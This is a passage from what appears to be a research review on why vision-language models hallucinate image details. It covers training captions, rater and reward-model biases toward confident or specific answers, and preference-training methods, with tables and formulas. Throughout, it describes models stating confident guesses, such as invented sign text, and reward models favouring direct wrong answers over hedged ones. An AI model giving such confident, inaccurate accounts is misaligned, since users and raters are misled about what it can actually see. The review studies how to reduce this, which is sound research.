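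The scores for 112 pixels are doubtful because all of them also appear in a second comparison, labeled as a smaller model's scores at 224 pixels. At least one of the labels must be wrong. In the second comparison, raising the resolution from 224 to 336 pixels reduced the share of objects that were hallucinated from 21.7% to 18.9%, but the share of captions with a hallucinated object stayed at 79%.

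The drop from 74% to 64% doesn't depend on the doubtful figures, and it suggests that models invent fewer objects when they can see more. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training text, because a sharper image should help a model whatever captions it learned from.

Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, doubt that the vision encoder is the main cause of hallucination. They used CLIP, the encoder family in LLaVA, to pick the one caption without hallucinated objects from a set. Picking the caption whose vector was most similar to the image's was correct 22.6% of the time on MSCOCO photographs. When they also scored each noun separately and averaged the scores, accuracy rose to 62.2% without any training, so the encoder had kept information that the usual score didn't use. But encoders trained for the task reached about 85%, so the original encoder was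 still a limitation. The test also covers only objects that a noun can name, and a high score for "sign" doesn't mean that the encoder kept the letters on it.

If a detail survives encoding, a teacher with a better view can help. In *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026), a teacher that sees a close-up of a region trains a student that sees only the full image to find and describe that region. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes that a teacher's extra information can help when the student can recover it from the image. The student can't recover the text of a sign that resizing has made illegible.

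### Changing the captions instead

To measure the effect of training captions, researchers have to keep the model and the images fixed and change only the text. In 2024 it was unclear whether to add detail or remove it. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites one claim that training captions leave out too many details and another that they include more than models can perceive.

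Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, tested the second claim on DOCCI, a set of photographs with human-written captions that average 122 words. They turned each caption into questions and asked the model each question several times. If more than 20% of the answers to a question were wrong, they had Gemini edit the corresponding detail out of the caption. In one caption, "three limousines" became "vehicles", and the name on the Sahara hotel became "text written downward along the side of the building".

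Human judges found that 33.4% of LLaVA-1.5's statements were false after training on the original captions, and 17.1% after training on the edited ones. But the model's captions also shrank from 109 words to 55 and covered fewer of the true details.

A control experiment suggests that most of the improvement came from the shorter captions. When Yanuka and colleagues removed random information instead, the model's captions were again 55 words long, and the share of false statements fell from 47.2% to 34.7% by their automatic measure. Removing what the model didn't know brought the share down to 33.7%, one point lower. With another model, PaliGemma, the edited captions left the length of the output almost unchanged, and the improvement was only 3.3 points.

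This doesn't completely rule out unseen details as a cause, because random deletion removes some of them too. Length and visibility are also hard to separate. Feng and colleagues found that LLaVA describes smaller objects later in its captions, so a longer caption takes the model closer to its perceptual limit. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports about ten times as much hallucination in InstructBLIP's long captions as in its short ones.

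Detailed captions may harm a model partly by teaching it not to stop. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, measured how likely LLaVA-1.5 was to end its caption after each sentence. Adding noise to the image made it more likely to stop, and adding a second image made it less likely, so the model seems to compare what it has written with what it can see. Ordinary training interferes with this because the loss lowers the probability of stopping whenever the training caption continues at a point where the model would have stopped.

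Yue and colleagues removed the end marker from the calculation at those points and kept it where the caption actually ended. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with hallucinated objects fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, and their average length from 101 words to 76. The hallucination figures are CHAIR scores, so shorter captions may have produced fewer false alarms as well as fewer errors. The score on a measure that checks each statement against the image rose only from 87.0% to 88.4%. Stopping early also doesn't help a user who asks directly what a sign says.

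### A replication in newer models

In *ReflectCAP*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment with two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-4B. They fine-tuned only the language model, on 9,647 of the human-written DOCCI captions. For comparison, they also trained on captions that their own system had generated for the same photographs by prompting a model with notes about typical errors and omissions. Factuality is the share of statements that are true, and coverage is the share of questions about the image that someone could answer from the caption alone.

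| Model | Training captions | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 68.3% | 57.9% |
| | Human | 57.1% | 58.0% |
| | Generated | 69.9% | 63.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | None | 64.1% | 54.9% |
| | Human | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| | Generated | 66.5% | 61.6% |

The human captions made both models less truthful and barely more informative. The generated captions improved both scores, so their advantage can't come simply from saying less. Min and colleagues conclude that the human captions described details the models could not perceive. That is plausible, but human and generated captions also differ in style and in which details they mention, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of visibility.

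Another of their results suggests that a model can start inventing details without any training. Putting three human captions in the prompt as examples cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's factuality from 68.3% to 49.9%. Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 79.2% to 73.4%, and GPT-4.1-mini from 83.6% to 81.9%. A model that matches the level of detail in its examples will invent some of that detail if it can't see enough. The stronger models' factuality fell less, and that of the frontier models of late 2026 may fall less still, at least on ordinary photographs, but they would have the same problem with details too small for them to see.

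### Facts that a text model does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument about text models in a 2023 talk. The Decoder reported that his example was a training question asking for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model has never learned the title, training it to reply "Solo" teaches it to guess, even though the reply is correct. The people who write the training answers usually can't tell which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained to imitate a larger one.

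Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with the language model PaLM 2-S and questions about people, places and works. They called a fact unknown if the model failed to produce it in any of 170 attempts, and they varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. The model learned these facts much more slowly than the ones it already knew. As it learned them, it became worse at other questions:

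$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

Here $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as fractions of the training set, and accuracy is in percent. After 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, the model correctly answered just 55.8% of the test questions it had originally answered reliably. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes, the model correctly answered 95.6% of the same test questions, and unknown facts did almost no harm.

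Early stopping may work less well for images. In the experiment by Min and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's factuality had already fallen to 57.0% after one pass through the human captions, and it barely changed over two more. A likely explanation is that a model memorizes individual facts slowly but quickly learns how much detail an answer should contain. Memorizing would also help little here, because the text on one sign is almost useless for predicting the text on the next. A later text study, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), cautions that earlier work mixed different types of knowledge and mostly used questions the model had to answer from memory.

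How a model responds to questions it can't answer seems to depend on the fine-tuning examples it also couldn't answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a model learns one "blind guess" for all such examples, the response with the lowest average loss across them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's answers moved toward an even split between B and C.

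The same mechanism can teach a model to decline to answer. When Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", the model declined more often as new questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, it declined equally often whether or not it knew the answer. Schulman had argued that examples can teach a model how to express doubt, but that it needs reinforcement learning to learn when to do so. Kang's result suggests that examples can teach both if the developer knows which questions are unfamiliar to the model.

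Reward models behave similarly. When every unfamiliar example in a reward model's training data was a correct answer, the model learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct. A reward model that can't read a sign might therefore rate any plausible reading of it as correct, if most of the readings in its training data were right.

### Marking or leaving out the guesses

Zhai and colleagues tried a comparable relabeling with images. They used an object detector as a stand-in for what a vision encoder can make out, and put brackets around every object in the training captions that the detector had missed. A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA trained on these captions learned to bracket objects in the captions it wrote, about 1.7 per caption. Of the bracketed objects, 64% were hallucinated, compared with 17% of the others.

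The paper reports that hallucinated objects fell from 25.3% to 14.0%, but it changed the definition of the score for this test. The figures fit a definition in which bracketed objects count toward the total but never as hallucinations. When bracketed hallucinations are included, captions average about 2.4 hallucinated objects, the same as before. The model put nearly half of these in brackets, which is a useful warning to readers, although more than a third of all bracketed objects were really in the image.

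A second version can leave the guesses out. Zhai and colleagues froze the model and added one trainable matrix $W$, which changes the language model's output vector $e$ to

$$e' = e + \varepsilon W e$$

They trained $W$ with $\varepsilon = -1$ on captions that mentioned only detected objects, and with $\varepsilon = +1$ on captions that also included the missed ones. A user can then choose any value of $\varepsilon$ in between. The smaller model, trained without brackets, hallucinated 20.9% of objects at $-1$ and 26.6% at $+1$, compared with 25.3% in the original. Coverage hardly changed. A larger model improved much more, from 16.0% to 6.4%, but it kept the brackets, so the changed definition may account for some of that gain.

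## Studies of whether raters and reward models favour specific answers

A model that learned from captions to name signs it can't read may stop doing so in preference training if raters mark its guesses down. Whether they do depends on which properties of an answer they prefer. A rater who prefers "The sign reads BAKERY" to "I can't quite make it out, but it might be a food shop" may like how sure it sounds, or may simply want a name. Because the two answers differ in several ways, an experiment has to change one property at a time to find out which one raters favour.

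| Property | Changed version of "The sign reads BAKERY" |
|---|---|
| Confidence | "I'm not sure, but I think the sign reads BAKERY" |
| Specificity | "The sign belongs to a food shop" |
| Length | "The sign reads BAKERY. It hangs above the door and faces the street" |
| Willingness to answer | "The sign is too small to read" |

Writers on preference training often don't distinguish between doubt, refusals and minimal answers. In *The Polite Liar*, an essay on confident fabrication, DeVilling (2025) asserts that raters penalize all three, but doesn't measure this. Studies that have measured such preferences report more mixed results, and most of them used text rather than images.

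### Confidence

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets of preference labels for hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and emphatic phrases, such as "I'm 100% certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of preferred ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, the hedged answer was preferred 9% less often than the plain one. The labels show a mild bias against hedging and none in favor of emphasis. The bias against hedging may not reflect a dislike of hedging itself, because hedged answers may have been worse in other ways.

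The OpenAssistant project trained an open reward model on these datasets, and the model's bias is much stronger. When Zhou and colleagues had it score answers to questions about capital cities, plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers gives the plain one a 99.7% chance of being preferred. These one-line answers probably exaggerate the effect because they differ in little except their wording, though questions about image details, such as what a shop sign says, also get one-line answers.

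Plain wording also sounds confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to hard questions about capitals and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on plain and emphatic answers nearly 90% of the time and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones. A guessed shop name in a plain sentence will therefore probably sound certain, even though nothing in the wording expresses certainty.

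Confident wording can also hide mistakes from raters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, prompted text models to respond either authoritatively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error labels with their own more careful ones. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, and the cautious answers received the lowest quality ratings. However, the cautious prompt also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% and tended to shorten the answers, so the low ratings can't be attributed to tone alone. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the comparison of error labels.

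Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) review earlier research on human advisers in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They note that people often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge but don't necessarily respond badly to an adviser who communicates uncertainty.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of stated confidence by adding different confidence scores to otherwise identical copies of an answer. One copy had a score between 7 and 10, and the other had a score between 0 and 3. Reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, whether raters had originally preferred or rejected the answer.

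Leng and colleagues then fine-tuned a reward model with a loss that treats the two kinds of answer differently:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w,\text{high}) - r(y_w,\text{low})\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(y_l,\text{low}) - r(y_l,\text{high})\big)$$

Here $r(y_w,\text{high})$ is the reward for the preferred answer with a high score attached, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The first part favors high confidence in preferred answers, and the second favors low confidence in rejected ones. Afterward, the reward model did favor low scores on rejected answers. But the method uses raters' choices as a stand-in for correctness, so if raters had preferred an unsupported "BAKERY", it would teach the reward model to favor high confidence in that guess.

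### Removing the penalty for hedging

Newer reward models still penalize answers that express uncertainty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant model and four others at or near the top of a public leaderboard, using questions with known answers. Each answer had a direct version and a hedged version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones should rank the direct right answer first, followed by the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the direct wrong answer.

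All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer also cut their accuracy (how often they scored the right answer above a wrong one) by an average of 22.6%. So a reward model that could identify the right answer sometimes scored a wrong one higher because it sounded more certain.

Fein and colleagues repaired this without retraining. Just before a reward model computes its score, it represents the answer as a vector $\mathbf{h}$. They collected these vectors for many answers in both versions, subtracted the average direct vector from the average hedged one, and scaled the result to length 1. The resulting vector $\mathbf{p}$ points in the direction that separates hedged answers from direct ones. For each new answer, they removed the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along this direction:

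$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The reward model computes its score from $\mathbf{h}'$, so two answers whose vectors differ only along $\mathbf{p}$ now get the same score. In practice, hedging also changes the vector in other directions, so it can still affect the score. After the repair, the models still preferred direct answers when they had ranked a question's answers correctly, but they preferred hedged answers when they had ranked them wrongly. The old penalty on hedging had apparently hidden the models' sensitivity to doubt. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

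The same method worked less reliably on answers labelled "low", "medium" or "high" confidence. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the label a reward model favored and whether it ranked the answers correctly. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, presumably because those directions also carried useful information in the second model. A half-strength correction left the second model's correlation at 0.35.

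All of these experiments on confidence used text. Raters may pay less attention to tone when they can compare an answer with a photograph. If mud covers a digit in the photograph, though, they can't check it by looking more closely, and tone may matter as much as it does in text. The repair is also harder to extend to images than it looks, because it brings out uncertainty already present in the reward model, and a model that can't read a sign may have no uncertainty about a plausible shop name.

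### Specificity

For specificity, there is direct evidence from images. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, collected 30,000 conversations in which users uploaded an image, received answers from two anonymous models and voted for one. They measured specificity by counting the named entities in each answer, such as people, places and organizations. Then they extended the Bradley–Terry formula to separate the strength of a model from the style of its answers:

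$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_k$ is the normalized difference between their answers in property $k$, and $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly that property attracts votes.

| Task | $\gamma$ for length | $\gamma$ for named entities |
|---|---|---|
| All votes | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Describing an image | 0.46 | 0.09 |
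| Reading text in an image | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Interpreting a diagram | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Identifying objects, places or people | 0.17 | 0.25 |

In every category, users favored answers with more named entities, most of all when they wanted something identified. The effects are modest. Between equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in named entities raises the chance of winning from 50% to 53% across all votes, and to 56% for identification. Both are far below the 80% assumed in the digit example, but that example compared a guess with declining to answer, while these figures mostly reflect comparisons between two answers.

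The votes also can't show whether users like specific answers that are wrong. An answer that names a street counts as specific whether or not the photograph shows that street, and many users probably knew what was in their own pictures. Chou and colleagues emphasize that their data measure preference rather than factual accuracy. Users of a second arena, *WildVision* (2024), can give reasons for their votes, which might help show whether they like correct details or details in general.

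More careful raters also value specificity. In *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators compared detailed image descriptions. In one pair, the first description called the figure in a mural a woman, and the second called it "possibly a deity or spiritual figure". The annotators preferred the second because it was more informative. It was both more specific and less confident, so preferring specificity doesn't have to discourage honest hedging.

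Psychologists studied the underlying trade-off long before language models. In a 1995 paper, Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster asked people to judge numerical estimates given as ranges. A wide range is more likely to contain the true value, but it is less informative. People often preferred a narrow range that missed the truth to a wide one that contained it, even when they knew the right answer. Yaniv and Foster described these judgments with a penalty that people try to keep low:

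$$\frac{|t - m|}{g} + \alpha \ln g$$

The true value is $t$, the range has midpoint $m$ and width $g$, and $\alpha$ is how much the person values informativeness. Suppose a photograph shows 112 people. The answer "100 to 110" gets a penalty of $0.70 + 2.30\alpha$, and "50 to 200" gets $0.09 + 5.01\alpha$. Anyone with an $\alpha$ above about 0.23 prefers the first answer, even though its range doesn't include 112.

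This model suits counts, prices and dates, where a wrong answer can be close to the right one. If a sign says "BAKERY", the answer "BARBERS" is not close, so a rater who knows the answer has less reason to be lenient. Even irrelevant detail can persuade a rater who doesn't know the answer. In a 1989 experiment by Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus, mock jurors gave more weight to eyewitness testimony that included trivial details.

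Reward models may instead favour vague answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to make answers vaguer, then compared reward models' choices with those of three human judges per pair. The reward models chose the vague version more often than people did and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Language models acting as judges showed a similar gap. Vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so they may have drawn less criticism in the training data.

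That result doesn't show that a reward model would prefer "3 or 8" to "3". In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the specific answer explains how exercise reduces one kind of fat, while the vague one lists several general benefits. The vague answer therefore covers more benefits, whereas "3 or 8" only makes a weaker claim than "3". Their queries were mostly about language research, and none involved images. Reward models showed a similar preference for jargon, which makes an answer sound precise without adding information.

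### Length

Chou and colleagues found that length influenced votes more than any other feature of style, especially when users asked for a description. They suggest that most models describe the main subject of an image well enough, so voters judge by style instead. Users marked both answers as bad in 11% of votes on descriptions, compared with 21% of votes on questions that required reading text. A question about a sign thus seems to expose more failures than a request for a caption, since an invented detail in a caption is one statement among many.

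People want longer captions only up to a point. *RubiCap* (2026) reports that expert annotators preferred captions from its 7-billion-parameter model to those of a 32-billion-parameter model in 70% of comparisons. The larger model tended to write long captions with nested bullet points, which the annotators found hard to read.

Reward models differ in whether they favour longer answers. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school math problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model pad them to an average of 477. Padding made the OpenAssistant model more likely to rank the correct solution above a wrong one. It made several newer models less likely to do so, probably because their developers had tried to remove the earlier bias towards length and overcorrected. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested other recent reward models, which favoured the wordier version of an answer 60.1%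 of the time. Developers therefore can't assume that a reward model favours longer answers as people do in image arenas.

### Willingness to answer

Refusing to answer seems to lower ratings more than expressing doubt or being vague does. In the main experiment by Nahar and colleagues, 599 people each read 18 questions with prepared answers from an AI system and rated their satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the answers were refusals, and half of the rest were true and half were false.

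People were most satisfied with true answers. False answers scored about 0.75 points lower, and refusals roughly 1.5 points lower still. Participants had some sense that the false answers were wrong, since they rated them about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones, but they were still more satisfied with them than with refusals.

An unexplained refusal scored about 1.2, close to the minimum. Adding a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised this to 1.91 when two of the 18 answers were refusals. When four were refusals, explained ones scored 1.41, which was not significantly higher than unexplained ones. Refusing also did not increase participants' trust in a system's other answers, which they rated as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

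These results probably overstate the penalty for declining to read an illegible sign. Every question that Nahar and colleagues used had a known answer, so each refusal resembled false abstention. Someone who can see that a photograph is blurred may find "too small to read" reasonable. When the user can read the sign but the detail is lost to the model, the penalty could be as large as in the experiment, because the user may see no reason for the refusal.

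Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in model outputs and another group rate overall quality. Refusal lowered the quality ratings more than any other error, and much more than factual mistakes did. This was partly because the tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, where a refusal is rarely appropriate. But the crowdworkers also agreed far more about refusals than about factual errors, with agreement scores of 0.94 and 0.64, because refusals are easier to spot. The same is true of images, where a rater in a hurry will notice that a model declined to read a sign before noticing that another model misread it.

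Image votes provide little evidence to compare with this. VisionArena has a category for comparisons in which neither model refuses, and restricting the leaderboard to it barely changes the model rankings. That doesn't show how often a refusal loses, and safety refusals would fall into the same group as admissions that a detail is illegible.

The evidence on reward models has a similar gap. Zhou, Leng, Fein, Bharadwaj and their colleagues varied the wording of answers, but none of them compared an answer with declining to give one. A strong penalty for hedging makes it plausible that reward models also penalize declining, but they could treat the two quite differently, because "I think it's BAKERY" still names a shop and "too small to read" doesn't.

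### Raters who look closely

Much of the evidence for these biases comes from volunteers and crowdworkers. The annotators for CapArena were graduate students in natural language processing who had attended workshops on the task. They made 6,522 comparisons of descriptions of high-resolution photographs. Their guidelines told them to penalize hallucinations strictly, ignore style, and mark down a noticeably overlong description if the two were otherwise about equal. Two annotators judging the same pair agreed 78% of the time.

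Such raters penalize false details. In one pair of captions, a model wrote that a kitten was standing on its hind legs to take a stick from a dog, while a human wrote that it was leaping at the dog's face. Both captions were specific, and the annotators preferred the human one because it was more accurate.

A kitten's pose is much easier to check than small lettering. The annotators spent an average of 142 seconds on each comparison, long enough to enlarge the photograph, but we can't tell from that average whether they did. Cheng and colleagues also found that even the people who wrote the human captions occasionally missed details that GPT-4o included. An annotator who misses a small sign can't tell whether a model has read it or invented it.

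On 100 VisionArena comparisons, ordinary users agreed with PhD-student experts 72% of the time when ties were left out, almost as often as the experts agreed with one another (77%). The experts were recording their own preferences, however, so this agreement doesn't show that either group checked the details.

Rating guidelines can affect whether annotators favour specific captions. In *Mining Contextualized Visual Associations from Images for Creativity Understanding* (2025), a study of creative captions, annotators rated correctness from 1 to 4 and were instructed to give a 4 to any vague caption without mistakes. Under that rule, "The sign belongs to a food shop" scores as high as a correct "BAKERY" and higher than a wrong guess. CapArena's guidelines reward informativeness, so the correct "BAKERY" would rank first.

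### Vision-language models as judges

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often use a vision-language model as the judge. Cheng and colleagues gave such a judge a human-written reference caption along with the image, and it matched human preferences better than any other automatic method they tried. Model rankings from their automated benchmark of 600 examples have a 94.3% correlation with human rankings. Chou and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge answers to 500 prompts, and the resulting rankings had a 97.3% rank correlation with the public leaderboard.

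These figures describe rankings of whole models. A judge can reach them while misjudging many small details, because its mistakes partly cancel out over hundreds of images. A judge that favours long answers, as people do, would match a human leaderboard more closely because of that preference. Reference captions don't solve the problem either, since they may omit the small sign.

A judge that receives the same shrunken photograph as the model also can't see the lost details, so it has to choose the answer that seems more plausible. Recent research has begun to address this kind of failure. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) makes the main claim stated in its title, and *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) cites work on an "informativeness bias" in vision-language models that judge without seeing.

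A judge that ignores the image and a judge that can't make out the detail will make many of the same mistakes. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) calls a related problem in testing such judges the "perceptibility confound". Showing a judge the same image of a sign with the lettering at several sizes could distinguish the two cases. If its choices improve as the letters grow, it was using the image but couldn't read the smaller letters.

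## Experiments that use preference pairs to reduce visual hallucination

Instead of relying on a rater's taste, developers can build preference pairs in which the preferred answer is probably more accurate, because a person or a stronger model corrected it or because the model generated it from a better image. Training on a few thousand such pairs can remove most of the hallucinated objects from an older model's descriptions of photographs.

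*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) reports some of the strongest results. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 7,000 preference pairs reduced the share of its descriptions that mentioned an object not in the picture from 36.8% to 9.6% on the AMBER benchmark. The model also improved on three tests of general visual understanding, which suggests that the reduction didn't come only from more cautious descriptions. One of these tests, MMVP, uses questions about pairs of images that look different to people but have nearly the same representation in the CLIP encoder. The model got 30.6% of these pairs right, up from 23.3%.

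Preference training can reduce hallucination on ordinary photographs. Whether it also helps with details the model can't make out depends on how it reduces hallucination. The model may read the image better, say less, or decline to answer more often, and only better reading helps a user who wants to know what a small sign says.

### Corrections by people and by GPT-4V

In RLHF-V, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024, people rewrote the false parts of the model's image descriptions. Each corrected description became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. Training concentrated on the changed passages.

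*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes OPA-DPO, a method in which GPT-4V corrects LLaVA's answers to 4,800 prompts about images. GPT-4V receives each answer along with the image and a reference answer, scores every sentence for hallucination, and corrects the false sentences with as few changes as possible. Yang and colleagues fine-tune LLaVA on the corrected and reference answers so that it becomes likely to produce similar ones. They then run DPO with LLaVA's original answers as the rejected ones. An extra term in the loss compares the probability of a good answer given the full image with its probability when 30% of the pixels are masked, which pushes the model to depend on the image.

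AMBER makes it possible to check whether such models simply say less. Like CCEval, it compares the objects in a model's descriptions, here of 1,004 photographs, with a list of those present, and it measures coverage as well as hallucination. If a model mentions $C$ of every 100 listed objects, and a fraction $H$ of all the objects it mentions are hallucinated, then the number of false objects it mentions is roughly

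$$C \times \frac{H}{1-H}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to figures that Yang and colleagues report. The estimates are rough because AMBER averages $H$ over descriptions, and the rows for RLHF-V and mDPO come from other papers.

| Model and training | Training examples | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | True objects mentioned, per 100 listed | False objects mentioned, per 100 listed |
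|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 34.7% | 51.6 | 4.3 |
| with mDPO | 10,000 | 24.5% | 52.4 | 2.4 |
| with RLAIF-V | 16,000 | 16.2% | 50.4 | 1.6 |
| with OPA-DPO's fine-tuning only | 4,800 | 23.2% | 52.8 | 3.1 |
| with all of OPA-DPO | 4,800 | 11.6% | 47.9 | 1.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 31.8% | 51.9 | 3.8 |
| with RLHF-V | 1,400 | 25.1% | 46.1 | 3.1 |
| with all of OPA-DPO | 4,800 | 12.8% | 48.3 | 1.2 |

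A model that left out objects at random would lose true and false ones at the same rate. RLHF-V cut false objects by about 18% and true ones by 11%, which is fairly close to that pattern, so saying less could explain much of its improvement. OPA-DPO is far more selective. In the smaller model, it cut false objects by about 75% and true ones by only 7%.

The first stage of OPA-DPO, fine-tuning on corrected answers, removed false objects while coverage rose slightly. The second stage, preference training, removed another 2.1 false objects per 100 listed, but it also removed 4.9 true ones. Yang and colleagues describe the result as a slightly conservative strategy that avoids uncertain assertions and may omit ambiguous details.

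Their results on yes-or-no questions support the same conclusion. On 3,000 hard questions about whether an object is in a photograph, the trained 7B model answered yes less often. Its yes answers were right 95.6% of the time, up from 89.1%, but its accuracy over all questions fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. So the model had become more cautious about objects without getting better at recognizing them. That caution could still be useful near the perceptual limit, if the objects the model leaves out are the ones it can't see well.

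Two other methods removed many false objects with little or no loss of coverage, so caution doesn't fully explain the reduction in hallucination. mDPO adds comparisons between original and damaged images, a technique OPA-DPO later adopted. RLAIF-V samples several answers from the model itself, has another model score them claim by claim, and prefers the answer with fewer errors. But RLAIF-V seems to have made the model worse at other visual tasks. When Nam and Jeong tested the trained model on CV-Bench, which asks about counting, position and depth, its accuracy was 42.4%, compared with 61.9% for the original LLaVA.

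### Answers to a closer or cleaner view

P2-DPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses images and questions from the RLHF-V dataset but not its human labels. The model being trained generates both answers in each preference pair.

For one type of pair, the model first answers a question after a prompt that tells it to locate the relevant region. Software maps which image patches the model attends to, slides boxes of several sizes over this map, and chooses the box where attention stands out most sharply from its surroundings. The model then produces the preferred answer from the photograph plus a crop of the chosen region, and the rejected answer from the photograph with that region partly erased.

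For the other type, the rejected answer comes from a copy of the photograph with random noise added. The preferred answer comes from the clean photograph, and at each step of generating it, the software raises the scores of tokens that the clean image supports more than the noisy one.

Zhang and colleagues made 5,733 pairs and kept 5,446 after filtering out disfluent answers and pairs with extreme differences in probability. To check the pairs, they had Qwen3-Max compare the answers with human-written ones. It flagged 510 of the original pairs because the preferred answer was clearly bad or worse than the rejected one. The filter had removed 236 of these, so about 5% of the final training pairs were still suspect, which is a low rate for data that required no human labels.

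Alongside DPO, they use a second loss that increases the following quantity for preferred answers:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid \text{photograph, crop}, q) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid \text{erased photograph}, q)$$

Here $q$ is the question. For the answer "BAKERY", $\Delta$ is large if the model assigns the word a high probability when it has a crop of the sign and a low probability when the sign is erased. Increasing $\Delta$ therefore makes the model's confidence depend on the visual evidence, which is the right behavior to train for a sign the model can't read. Without this loss, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object rose from 29.3% to 33.1%.

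| Test of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | DPO on RLHF-V's human pairs | P2-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER: descriptions with a hallucinated object | 36.4% | 34.5% | 26.7% |
| MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| HallusionBench: accuracy | 48.2% | 51.3% | 55.6% |
| POPE: F1 score | 85.1 | 86.4 | 87.4 |

(The 26.7% for P2-DPO on AMBER conflicts with the 29.3% that the paper gives for the same method when it tests the effect of removing each part.)

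P2-DPO beat training on human corrections in every row. Zhang and colleagues don't report coverage or length, so the AMBER result could partly reflect shorter descriptions. Length can't explain the gains on POPE and HallusionBench, which ask yes-or-no questions. But the original model did no better than chance on HallusionBench, and 55.6% is still not far above chance.

### Answers to sharp and shrunken images

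*VisualDeltas* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds simpler preference pairs by asking a model the same question about an image at full size and again about a copy shrunk to 10% of its width and height. It prefers the answer based on the full-size image. One version of the method keeps every pair, and the other uses known answers to keep only pairs in which the full-size answer was right and the small-image answer was wrong.

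They trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on questions about tables (the HiTab dataset) or photographs. On HiTab, the model answered 38.3% of questions correctly with the full-size image but incorrectly with the image shrunk to 10%. It was right both times on 28.8% and wrong both times on 28.3%. On the remaining 4.6%, it was right only with the shrunken image, so the version without labels learns the wrong preference from those pairs.

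| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on HiTab | HiTab | WikiTQ (tables) | VQA (photographs) | GQA (photographs) | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.9% | 66.4% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 24.9% |
| All pairs | 71.9% | 67.2% | 62.7% | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| Pairs selected with known answers | 71.4% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 42.9% | 25.1% |

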